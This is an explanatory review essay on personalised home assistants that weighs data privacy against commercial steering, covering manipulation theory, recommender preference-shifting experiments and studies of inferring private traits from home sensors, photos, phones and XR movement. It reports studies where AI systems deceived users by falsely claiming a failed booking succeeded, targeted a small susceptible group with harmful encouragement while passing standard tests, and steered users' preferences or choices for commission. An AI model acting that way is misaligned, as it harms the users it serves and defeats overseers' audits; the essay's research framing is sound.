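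Weak enforcement could undo some of this. Shortly before the Act took effect, Maryland's consumer protection division had one attorney with the necessary privacy expertise and no technologists, and it expected to carry out few or no proactive investigations. Connecticut had six attorneys and a technical expert. A large company with a good legal team could probably operate under Maryland's rules with little difficulty.

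The loss of useful services remains the more serious objection. In *Personalised AI*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, accepts that personalised systems may need more personal information to be useful, and that some privacy techniques could make them less effective. Limiting collection to what a requested service needs would still let someone with epilepsy use a seizure monitor that records her movements at night, because the monitor can't work without that data. The limits would instead disadvantage people who would gladly hand over all their data in return for suggestions they hadn't thought to ask for.

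## The case that steering is the main danger

Suppose the company behind Ruth and Tomek's assistant deleted its motion logs every morning, kept Tomek's profile on a device inside the flat and never sold the data. A thief or an insurer would find it much harder to learn how he sleeps. But the kitchen screen could still show him the mattress that pays £40 in commission instead of the one he is more likely to want.

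People who think steering is the main danger argue that privacy rules can miss this harm because no data has leaked. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that lost money is the smaller part of the harm. If Tomek is steered into overpaying for a mattress, he loses money, but he also acts for reasons he can't recognise, so the decision is less his own.

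A home assistant can also make suggestions every day for years. If these slowly changed what Tomek wanted, he would probably never complain, because he would like the result. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", in which the system's objectives become part of what the user wants, so the system appears to be serving the user. This is the most worrying version of the argument, because consent, satisfaction scores and the freedom to leave all depend on the user's wants, which the system may have changed.

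Klenk and Hancock challenge the claim about autonomy in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues. They argue that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. That seems right, and choosing one mattress badly hardly deprives Tomek of his autonomy. But steering could still seriously harm him if he keeps buying things that suit the seller better than they suit him, and has no way to tell.

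### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, and coercion takes away their other options, but both happen in the open. Manipulators may lie, or play on guilt, temptation or the urge to follow the crowd.

The assistant's ranking rule is certainly hidden from Tomek, but it is less clear whether the rule exploits a weakness. At breakfast it relies mostly on people's tendency to take what is in front of them. At 3.30 in the morning it would rely on his exhaustion, and the definition would clearly apply. A label reading "we earn £40 if you buy this" would take even the night-time offer outside the definition, although he would be too exhausted to think about it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes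 a similar point, that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes misleads. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does not require a weakness. It defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which covers the commission ranking at any hour.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung focuses on how the influence works. A nudge, in the sense Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made famous, is a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump is a fixed nudge that slows ambulances along with everyone else. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the car's new position.

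Yeung calls this second kind a hypernudge. It uses feedback in three directions: a person's behaviour changes the choices they see next, their data goes back to the designer for other uses, and trends across the whole population alter what each individual sees. The assistant fits this well. If Tomek ignores the mattress, the screen may show him thicker curtains, and sales to other poor sleepers affect what it shows him after that. But the heating schedule works in much the same way, so calling something a hypernudge doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Yeung addresses that question through two common criticisms of nudging, that designers may have bad motives and that even a well-meant nudge may bypass a person's reasoning.

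The law professor Ryan Calo focused on commerce in 2014. Susser and colleagues quote his warning that firms will be able to discover and exploit the limits of each consumer's ability to pursue their own interests. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, report that he describes market manipulation as "nudging for profit". Of these accounts, his fits the commission ranking most directly, since the second mattress is on the screen only because it should earn the company more. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till also nudges for profit, but it uses one layout for everybody, while the assistant can look for the hour at which Tomek in particular gives in. Calo's account is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what Tomek's interests are. If the £40 mattress were better for his back, showing it to him for profit would still have served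 his interests.

Carroll and colleagues don't offer a single definition. They separate four questions, which give these answers for the assistant:

| Test | Question | Answer for the commission ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person increase the system's reward? | Yes, since its reward is commission |
| Intent | Does the system systematically choose its behaviour for the effect on that reward? | Yes, in a thin sense: if the two commissions changed places, so would the mattresses |
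| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to influence them? | Yes, unless the screen explains the ranking |
| Harm | Would the person have been better off without the influence? | Unknown, because it depends on what Tomek would otherwise have bought |

Intent here doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and the designers remain responsible for what it does. Carroll and colleagues find problems with all four tests. For example, asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires a comparison with life without the system, which could mean random suggestions, a competitor's suggestions or none. Carroll and colleagues also reject the simple solution of treating all intentional influence as manipulation, because it would include a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn.

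For a home assistant, the incentive to steer is probably the best thing to check first, because an inspector could identify it from the ranking rule without knowing what Tomek was thinking. The incentive alone can't prove that the system steers people, since a system may never act on it.

### The defence of nudging

Thaler and Sunstein reply to critics that somebody has to arrange people's choices, and every arrangement influences them, so designers may as well do it for people's benefit. The benefits can be large. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study in which automatic enrolment raised new employees' participation in US retirement plans from 49% to 86%. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues point to organ donation, where registrations rise greatly if people are donors unless they opt out. By this reasoning, we can't object to the kitchen screen just because the order of the mattresses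 affects what Tomek buys, since it has to show one of them first.

This is a good defence of having an order, but not of ordering by commission. Susser and colleagues judge nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit or correct a bias. They approve of nutrition labels, which help people stop and think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates customers when it puts healthier food at eye level, though they add that the benefits might justify it.

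The retirement default also differs from the kitchen screen because an employer typically offers the same default to all new staff, and a union or a journalist can read it. The screen may show Ruth and Tomek different offers, and no outsider sees them. It can also try a new offer each morning until one works, whereas the pension scheme doesn't vary its default this way.

*Self++* (2026), a design framework for extended reality (virtual, augmented and mixed reality), would allow nudges that draw attention to options that fit the user's own goals, but not nudges that covertly redirect those goals or exploit vulnerabilities. If Tomek had asked for help getting to bed earlier, the assistant could dim the hall light at eleven. Selling is harder to fit in because the goal is the company's. The screen in Ruth's kitchen currently both assists and sells. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a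 Good Thing)* (2026) proposes using a separate system for each job: a buyer's assistant with no obligations to merchants, and a sales agent that openly discloses that it is selling.

### How steering can arise without anyone intending it

The company in the mattress example chose to rank by commission, but steering can also result from a goal that sounds harmless, such as getting people to accept more suggestions.

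Suppose the assistant suggests one item for the living room each day, in either style A or style B. Tomek accepts 30% of the suggestions in style A, and this never changes. He accepts style B only 20% of the time at first, but he gets used to it, and each showing adds 2 percentage points up to a maximum of 50%. The expected totals over 30 days are

always A: 30 × 0.30 = 9 acceptances

always B: (0.20 + 0.22 + … + 0.50) + 14 × 0.50 = 5.6 + 7 = 12.6 acceptances

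The sum in brackets covers the first 16 days, after which his taste for B has reached its maximum. A system that optimises only today's suggestion picks A every time, because 30% is higher than 20%, but a system that plans for the whole month can learn to pick B and so change Tomek's taste.

The two styles draw level after 11 days, at 3.3 acceptances each. An engineer who lengthens the planning period from a week to a month, to stop the assistant from favouring quick clicks, might therefore unknowingly create a system that shifts preferences, without writing any code about taste. Under Susser and colleagues' definition this might not count as manipulation, because nobody intended it. Carroll and colleagues wanted to fill this gap.

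Tomek has not clearly lost anything. A month of B is worth only 30 × 0.20 = 6 acceptances by his original taste, against 9 for A, but he is better off with B by the taste he has at the end. People come to like coffee by drinking it, and few regret it. The better objection to the steering is that the system picked B to increase its own total acceptances, and would have done the same if B had been twice the price.

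The company may not even be able to tell from its records that a preference has shifted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a system learns little about a person's interest in a category that it rarely shows them. If a temporary campaign then shows them that category, the system may recommend more of it afterwards because it has detected an interest they already had. Tomek's acceptance of B may likewise have risen because the assistant got better at finding the B items he already liked.

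Companies reward recommenders for later engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that a recommender trained on signals of what users did later significantly improved engagement and retention in live tests. Changing users' tastes can help such a system increase later engagement, although the paper doesn't show that this one changed anyone's tastes.

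### Early experiments on shifting preferences

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used simulations to examine algorithms that change the data they will later receive. Such changes can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it predicted. But a news recommender might improve its accuracy by making its readers more predictable, or by driving away the unpredictable ones.

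Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a system can detect. In the living-room example, B is the better choice from the first day if results are counted over a month, but a system that looks only at today's results can't detect this. They built a small test in which making a deliberately bad prediction made later predictions easier. Systems given ordinary training didn't learn to do this. They often did once the training had an outer layer, which ran several copies of the system and replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, even though the measure of success was the same. So a system trained only on immediate results is not necessarily safe. A furniture company that ran ten of them and kept whichever sold most over a year might select the one that changed customers' tastes.

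Their remedy was to keep moving each copy to a different environment, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in their simulated news recommender.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Their system made 30 recommendations to each simulated reader, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. The simulated readers became more attached to their own side when they saw articles from the other side.

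The system learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-leaning reader, it spent roughly the first quarter finding out what they liked. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which the reader was unlikely to click, and spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-leaning readers, and did not use the strategy on the centrist because it couldn't shift them. It also used the strategy on readers who were not in its training. A much simpler policy, which tried sources at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the most successful, earned similar rewards. This suggests that a company might give up this kind of steering without losing much, but also that training can produce it even when there is little to gain.

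A useful test, based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, is whether the system would make the same recommendations if they had no effect on people's preferences. In the living-room example it would not, because if Tomek's acceptance of B stayed at 20%, the system would show him A.

### Putting a price on changed tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a remedy. The designer first trains a model on records of what people saw and chose, and uses it to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. This happens before anyone uses the new system. The designer then compares the predicted change with changes that seem safe. One comparison is with the person's starting tastes. Another is with the tastes they would develop if they saw random recommendations, as a rough substitute for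 natural change. The recommender's new goal is

value by current tastes + v × value by starting tastes + w × value by "natural" tastes

The designer chooses the weights v and w. Without the last term, the totals in the living-room example are 9 + 9v for A and 12.6 + 6v for B. If v is 1, B still has the higher total, 18.6 to 18, and A overtakes it only if v is above 1.2. Whether the system changes Tomek's taste therefore depends on the value the company picks for v. The "natural" comparison also has a problem, because random suggestions would show him B on about half the days and push his taste most of the way to 50% anyway.

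In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a long-term planner without penalties scored 7.49 for engagement, but its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by the users' initial tastes. With penalties, it scored 5.28 for engagement and 6.21 by initial tastes. Engagement fell by about 30%, which any company would notice, though the researchers call this "slightly lower engagement". The loss is only about 8% compared with a short-sighted system, which scored 5.71. The researchers simulated the users and deliberately chose a setting in which a planner would benefit from changing their preferences.

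*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what a system should aim for when people's preferences can change, and finds that each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a chosen baseline. Suppose the assistant had to stop showing B after raising Tomek's taste for it by 10 points. Five days of B and 25 of A would give 1.2 + 7.5 = 8.7 acceptances, fewer than the 9 from showing A for all 30 days, so the system would have no incentive to steer him. A limit is neater than a penalty, but someone still has to choose its size and the baseline.

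*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people can limit how far their opinions drift by adjusting how much they engage with recommended content. However, someone who hasn't noticed any drift has little reason to adjust.

### Systems that find the susceptible users

A system may also learn to treat a few people badly while treating everyone else well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up clicks. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small by current standards and already had safety training.

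In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to it as they would to a therapist about problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them were susceptible, meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

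An ordinary inspection could easily miss this. If an assistant exploits 20 tenants in a block of 1,000 flats, an inspector who visits 50 flats at random has more than a one-in-three chance of meeting none of those tenants. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

The obvious fixes did poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of that data helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

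No real people took part, and other language models generated the feedback. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to identify a small susceptible group, but not how often commercial products do so. This is still a serious problem for personalisation, because personalised systems are designed to detect what each person responds to.

Researchers have since looked for subtler forms of steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a synthetic test in which a shopping assistant steers by choosing its questions. If the mattress it is promoting is the firmer one, the assistant asks Tomek, the shopper, about firmness and never mentions price. He answers truthfully, and an honest recommender unaware of the commission picks that mattress. An auditor who checked only the final ranking would find nothing wrong.

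Tools for catching such behaviour are at an early stage. *TourMart* (2026) presents one for auditing commission steering by travel assistants, but leaves testing with people to future work. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses how to measure and detect manipulation that targets vulnerable users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model tries to manipulate separately from whether it succeeds, which matters because a failed attempt is still a warning sign. Shoppers may struggle to spot steering themselves because, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out, they can scroll past an ordinary advert but cannot as easily separate a promotion from the conversation around it.

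### Surroundings that adapt to each viewer

Steering has so far come from a screen or a chatbot, but Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, argues that it could soon come from the user's surroundings. Augmented reality glasses add virtual objects to the wearer's view of a real place. If these objects stay in position and behave as the wearer expects, Rosenberg says, people accept them as part of the place, even when the image isn't perfect.

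Rosenberg compares the danger to a thermostat, which measures the temperature, adjusts the heating and measures again. In his version, the system controls a person to achieve a sponsor's goal. The glasses present something meant to influence the wearer, detect the reaction from signs such as gaze, expression or pupil size, adjust the approach and repeat.

In Rosenberg's main example, a man who wants a new car is sitting in a coffeehouse when the system adds a virtual couple at the next table while he is looking elsewhere. They chat about nothing in particular until he starts to listen, and then say how pleased they are with their new car. When he seems more interested in the engine than the sound system, they talk about the engine. Rosenberg also imagines shops that brighten the more expensive aisles for certain customers or put up virtual barriers to keep them out of other aisles.

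Two customers in the same shop could see different things, so neither could easily discover the steering by asking the other. The loop also needs no lasting profile, because the glasses can respond to a reaction and delete the data a second later. A strict limit on storing data would therefore not prevent this kind of steering, which is a strong reason to treat steering as a danger in its own right.

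Rosenberg proposes several rules:

- a ban on real-time feedback loops that AI agents use to make themselves more persuasive
- a ban on keeping the location and behaviour data that the glasses need in order to work
- limits on tracking emotions, and a clear notice whenever it happens
- visible markers, such as a glow, on virtual objects that are there as advertising
- virtual salespeople who look different from real staff, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor
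- a ban on avatars that borrow the user's own face, voice or mannerisms to gain trust

All of this is argument rather than measurement. Rosenberg didn't test the coffeehouse couple on anyone, and he is making a prediction when he suggests that such loops could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed. Evidence from robots gives some reason to doubt that physical presence always makes influence stronger. Andriella and colleagues cite studies in which robots were more persuasive than computers, but also others that found no difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart or a smart speaker.

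The ban on feedback loops would do the most to address the problem, but it would be difficult to draft. A virtual fitness trainer also encourages people, watches how they respond and adjusts, and many users would want that. Regulators would have to decide whose goal the loop serves, which is hard when one company provides both the training and the shop. Markers would be easier to enforce. Tomek would know from a mattress's glow that somebody had paid to put it there, but not that the system had waited until he looked tired to show it.

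## How much ordinary behaviour reveals, and to whom

A system can wait until Tomek looks tired only if it can detect his tiredness, and a log of his lights and heating endangers his privacy only if somebody can infer something private from it. People who want limits on data and people who fear steering both assume that systems can make such inferences. The evidence for this assumption is stronger for some kinds of data than for others.

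### How weak clues add up

Suppose that 2% of homes have a newborn baby, and that some signal is 20 times likelier in those homes than in the rest. It might be a kitchen light that comes on for ten minutes at a time, several times a night. Out of every 100 homes, 2 have a newborn and 98 don't. Each independent signal multiplies the first of those numbers by 20:

no signal: 2 ÷ (2 + 98) = 2%

one signal: 40 ÷ (40 + 98) = 29%

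two signals: 800 ÷ (800 + 98) = 89%

If only one signal, such as a light, suggests a newborn, the household probably doesn't have one. With a second signal, such as a washing machine that now runs every day, it very probably does, although few people would think of either as information about a baby.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 homes have a newborn, and each signal appears independently in 80% of those homes and 4% of the others. Selecting the homes with both signals would find 128 with a newborn and about 16 without, and miss the other 72 with a newborn. That list would be very useful to a company that sells nappies, though the 16 households without a newborn would get irrelevant adverts.

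The result depends heavily on the signals being independent. If the second signal were a kettle boiling at 3 am, it would add much less, because anyone who is up at night may switch on both the light and the kettle. If, among homes where the light comes on, those with a newborn are only twice as likely as the others to boil the kettle, the probability rises to 45% instead of 89%.

Twenty is also a generous figure. A detector that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a home has a newborn, would go off in 80% of homes with a newborn and 20% of homes without. It is only four times as likely to go off where there is a newborn, so an alarm raises the probability of one from 2% to just 7.5%. When a fact is rare, a detector that is 80% accurate can therefore be wrong most of the times it goes off.

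### Sensors and meters in the home

The manufacturer in Nissenbaum's example thought sensors for temperature, light and motion raised no privacy concern. In *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*, Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026) trained three models to tell whether anyone was at home in a Stockholm student flat, using similar readings (carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity). On later data from the same flat, the models were right 82% to 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for always answering "occupied".

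In another flat in the same building, two of the models were right only about 71% of the time. The paper concludes that the third model kept its accuracy there, but that model's results for the two flats match to the fourth decimal place. This looks like a copying error, so the conclusion is unreliable. The other two models' accuracy fell even though both flats housed students of about the same age and had the same kind of sensors. Accuracy would probably be lower still in a family house.

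Sound also gives some indication of whether anyone is home. *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026) describes tests in six homes, with the models for each home trained only on data from the other five. Their best balanced accuracy was about 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Every home was loudest in the ten minutes after someone arrived and the ten minutes before someone left, which suggests that such a detector can pick up the noise of people coming and going.

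These results concern whether anyone is home. Ruth and Tomek's assistant also has to work out which of them is awake, and there is very little evidence on how well such systems can do this. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) cites a survey of 46 studies on monitoring health in smart homes. Only a few of the studies reported accuracy for detecting more than one person, and no clinical study that used room sensors had validated them in a realistic shared home. The company may accurately log a light at 3 am and still not know who switched it on. This gives Tomek some protection, but it also means that Ruth could be labelled a "poor sleeper" instead.

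*Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) lists what researchers consider detectable from a home's electricity use, including habits, beliefs, employment status, and illness or disability. The list cites more than two dozen works for the use of particular appliances, but only two for illness or disability and one for employment status.

Even appliances are hard to pick out when the meter takes a reading only every half hour. *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (2026) presents a method for estimating each appliance's electricity use from such readings in Irish homes. Asking households which appliances they owned improved the estimates for typical homes. It failed for unusual ones, because owning an appliance, such as an electric oven, doesn't show how much someone uses it.

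People outside the company that runs the devices can also learn from them. Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, found that an eavesdropper with ordinary computing skills could use encrypted wireless traffic to work out a resident's daily routine and when two overnight guests slept. They studied one flat for three weeks, with the residents' consent, and placed their receivers in its living room, whereas a real neighbour would have at least one more wall in the way. The guests are still a good example of bystanders, since they owned none of the smart devices and only brought their phones.

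### Photographs of rooms

A picture of a room can reveal more than a motion sensor, because people fill rooms with things they have chosen. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested models that accept pictures as well as text. They used images posted on Reddit, most of which showed no part of a person. In one example, the model inferred from a football team's logo on a dormitory wall that the room was in Wisconsin.

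The researchers first labelled the pictures by hand and checked the labels against each poster's recent comments. The 554 labels covered facts such as age, sex, income, education and place of residence. GPT-4V, the best of the seven models, got 77.6% of them right. It did best on sex, at 94.5%, and worst on income, at 46.3%. It scored 87% on place of residence, where naming the right country was enough, but it found the right city or state less than 60% of the time.

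The cost may matter more than the accuracy. The researchers spent about 40 hours on labelling, which they valued at $1,400, while GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12. A nosy person could always study one stranger's bookshelf, but automation could make it affordable to study a million, which hardly anyone would pay people to do.

The 77.6% figure measures how closely a model matched patient human investigators on revealing photographs. The researchers chose forums that were likely to contain suitable pictures, and they recorded a label only when they could work out the answer themselves from the picture. An ordinary snapshot of a bedroom must reveal its owner's personal details less often. However, GPT-4V is long out of date, and Tömekçe and colleagues found that models with better general abilities were also better at this task.

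A later paper, *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), notes that combining clues from multiple images produces increasingly detailed profiles. A home camera or a camera-equipped robot vacuum cleaner could supply such a series of images without anyone choosing to post one.

Income seems hard to infer with these methods. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports a test on invented profiles in which models received either text alone or text with pictures. Adding pictures raised the average score for sex from 18.53 to 92.92, but every model scored below 6 on income. Yet when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China about what AI could learn from their videos (*Through Their Eyes*, 2025), seven mentioned income. One suggested that a model could recognise Nordic furniture in a video of someone's home and estimate the family's income from it. That estimate could be wrong,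 since many people own cheap copies of expensive furniture.

### Phones and conversations

Most of these tests use data that researchers collected or made up for the purpose. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, instead ran a test on 465 people's own phones. Their app passed ten photos, the contact list, the calendar and the current location to two openly available models. The system then showed each person the five inferences it rated most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate.

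Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. About one in nine inferences concerned physical or mental health. The clues were often mundane. A calendar entry with the word "ultrasound" suggested a pregnancy, and names of organisations in a contact list suggested the owner belonged to a particular church.

Nearly a third of the inferences were somewhat or extremely inaccurate, and errors about income were the most common. The system tended to classify people living in well-off areas as well off. Low earners were heavily overrepresented among the participants, so this probably caused more errors than it would in the general population. Another common error was attributing a true fact to the wrong person. For example, the system inferred from photos of someone beside a horse that the phone's owner might ride, but the rider was the owner's daughter.

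The accuracy ratings may also be slightly inflated. Almost a quarter of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them", and it is hard to disagree with a statement that you or someone you know has been through a stressful time. Radway and colleagues argue that the results nonetheless understate what a large company could do, because it would have far more than ten photos and three minutes of computing. That is plausible, but more data about Ruth would also include more about Tomek, with more chances to confuse them.

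Half the participants said afterwards that they would change how they grant permissions to apps. They had already been making such choices for years, which is evidence against the view that informed choice is enough.

Tömekçe and colleagues describe earlier work by Staab and colleagues in which GPT-4 inferred facts such as age, sex and location from the text of people's online posts almost as accurately as humans. The audit by Dash and colleagues showed that chat histories require less inference, because people often tell a chatbot their troubles outright.

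### Movement in extended reality

A headset has to track its wearer's movements to work, so wearers can't withhold that data the way they can keep photos off the internet. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 papers on what those movements reveal in extended reality, 62 of which test ways to extract private facts. Head movements feature in 40 of the 62, and hand and eye movements in 28 each.

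The headset's maker receives all the data. App developers receive whatever the platform passes on, and other users can record an avatar and estimate the wearer's movements from the video. Anyone can download recordings that players have uploaded, and one collection covers 105,000 people. Changing the avatar and username doesn't do much to hide the wearer's identity, because the wearer still moves in the same way.

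Of the 62 papers, 49 study whether a system can recognise a person from their movements. Only eight look at demographic data such as age or sex, eight at health, seven at mental or emotional states, and three at behaviour, intentions or preferences. The evidence that headsets can recognise people is therefore much broader than the evidence that they can read someone's interests within seconds, which Rosenberg's coffeehouse scenario depends on.

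In principle, these methods are not difficult to extend. A developer who has trained a model to predict who is moving can often retrain it to predict sex by using the same recordings and replacing the names with the labels "male" and "female". Ibragimov and colleagues call two earlier studies by Nair and colleagues the broadest so far. Each covered four of the five kinds of private fact.

Accuracy figures for recognition need care because they depend on how many people the system has to choose between. As Ibragimov and colleagues explain, an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance with two candidates but far better than chance with 55,000. The 50 papers in the review that test defences used between 4 and 56,082 participants, with a median of 61. Only one paper in the whole review measured how performance changes with the number of candidates.

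Testing a system on a closed set of candidates can make it look much better than it is. Suppose it wrongly matches a recording to one stranger in every 1,000. In a test with 61 people, it would have about a 6% chance of producing any false matches. Among a million headset owners, it would produce about 1,000, and the right person would be mixed in with them. But a company that already knows the recording came from Ruth's flat has only two or three candidates to consider. Recognition from movement may therefore work better inside the home than for strangers searching the whole world.

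Eye movements can show what holds a person's attention. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that connect where people look, and for how long, with mental workload, personality, emotions, neurological conditions and preferences. None of those studies used extended reality, although Maynard and colleagues expect the findings to carry over. Their own experiments showed that an app could estimate a wearer's gaze to within about one to four degrees without permission to use the eye tracker. The researchers didn't infer anything private from those estimates, but a user who denies that permission may have less protection than they think.

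### Four routes for a private fact

A company could respond to all this by checking each part of its product: the sensors, the model, the profile and the shop. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, argue that every part could pass and the whole could still expose someone. They distinguish four overlapping channels:

- Data-access leakage happens when a system fetches or passes on more than a task needs, or more than the user expects. An assistant that recommends a restaurant might look through medical information for allergies.
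- Inferential leakage happens when a system works out something sensitive that the task doesn't call for. A shopping assistant might detect a major life event from a few searches.
- Behavioural leakage happens when onlookers learn something from the tailored output, as Ruth may when the kitchen screen keeps showing mattresses.
- Compositional leakage is aggregation across the parts of a system or over time, as when a calendar entry, an old conversation and a run of recommendations together reveal that someone is having medical treatment.

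Salha-Galvan and Xu trace a medical appointment through all four, and the same could easily happen in the flat. Suppose Tomek has an appointment at a sleep clinic on Thursday. The assistant opens his calendar to decide when to heat his room, although it needs only the fact that he will be out. It infers a sleep disorder from the clinic's name, and the kitchen screen starts to offer blackout curtains. Ruth might think nothing of the curtains alone, but she has also seen the mattress and the dimmed hall light, and she knows that Tomek was out on Thursday.

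They do not treat every inference as a violation, since personalisation requires inference. They judge a sensitive inference by whether it is necessary for the task or reasonably expected, and by what happens to it afterwards. This approach is close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity and is similarly hard to apply to new devices.

The paper sets four requirements for a privacy audit. An auditor should follow a system over many interactions, because a week of individually harmless suggestions may together disclose private information. The audit should also cover how data moves through the system, including which data it retrieves, which outside tools receive the data and what it keeps. It should test both what the system can infer and what an onlooker can learn from its output. Finally, it should measure usefulness alongside privacy, because a system that did nothing would otherwise score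 best.

In the flat, an auditor could run the assistant for a month with made-up residents, one of whom sleeps badly, then check whether a visitor could tell which one. The second requirement is the hardest to check from outside, because only the company can show an auditor what data passes between its calendar software and its shop. Salha-Galvan and Xu make an argument but present no measurements, so they can't say which of the four channels leaks most in practice.

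They also warn against treating a narrow guarantee as a broad one. A company may be able to prove that its model did not memorise anybody's data in training, but that proof does not cover the profile that the finished system loads for Tomek every morning.

### When an assistant writes to someone else

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures behavioural leakage in assistants that answer messages for a user, such as a request to confirm a hotel booking. Earlier tests mostly checked whether an assistant states a secret. *InferPriv* also checks whether the person who receives the reply could guess it.

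The researchers invented ten personas and gave each one 27 ordinary memories about work, hobbies, shopping and the like. They then added three records that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes: type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress or low income. In each case, the assistant had to reply to one of ten routine messages about travel, lodging, meals or a work schedule. Excluding implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man, left 950 cases.

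Sometimes a reply must disclose a need to be useful, so the researchers counted leaks only where none of the three sensitive records contained a requirement that the reply had to address. This left 98 of the 100 pairings of attribute and message.

Another language model played the recipient. It saw only the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. Some guesses would be right by luck, or because of something in the ordinary memories, so the researchers ran every case again without the three sensitive records and subtracted the result:

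leakage = share guessed with the records − share guessed without them

For example, if the recipient guessed insomnia in 30% of cases with the records and in 4% without them, the leakage would be 26 percentage points. Without this baseline, a recipient that guessed insomnia for everyone would appear to be very good at inferring it from the records.

One of the cases shows that a single request can reveal a medical condition. A coordinator asks Paula, a persona with diabetes, whether she can attend a conference in Chicago and whether the hotel should know about any special needs. The assistant's reply never mentions diabetes, but it asks for a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin, and the recipient's first guess is diabetes. In a rerun without the diabetes records, the recipient guessed only that she was vegetarian. The assistant could have asked whether the room had a fridge without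 giving the reason.

That reply came from an assistant with ordinary instructions to personalise its answer. Huang and colleagues also tested a privacy prompt, which told the assistant not to overshare and to include only the personal details that the recipient needed. They tried both prompts on five models:

| Model | Stated directly, ordinary prompt | Inferable, ordinary prompt | Stated directly, privacy prompt | Inferable, privacy prompt |
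|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy prompt, outputs from the first three models contained almost no direct disclosures, but the recipient could still infer the attribute in 16% to 25% of cases. The prompt reduced usefulness very little. All five models still met every necessary requirement in at least 90% of the cases that had any.

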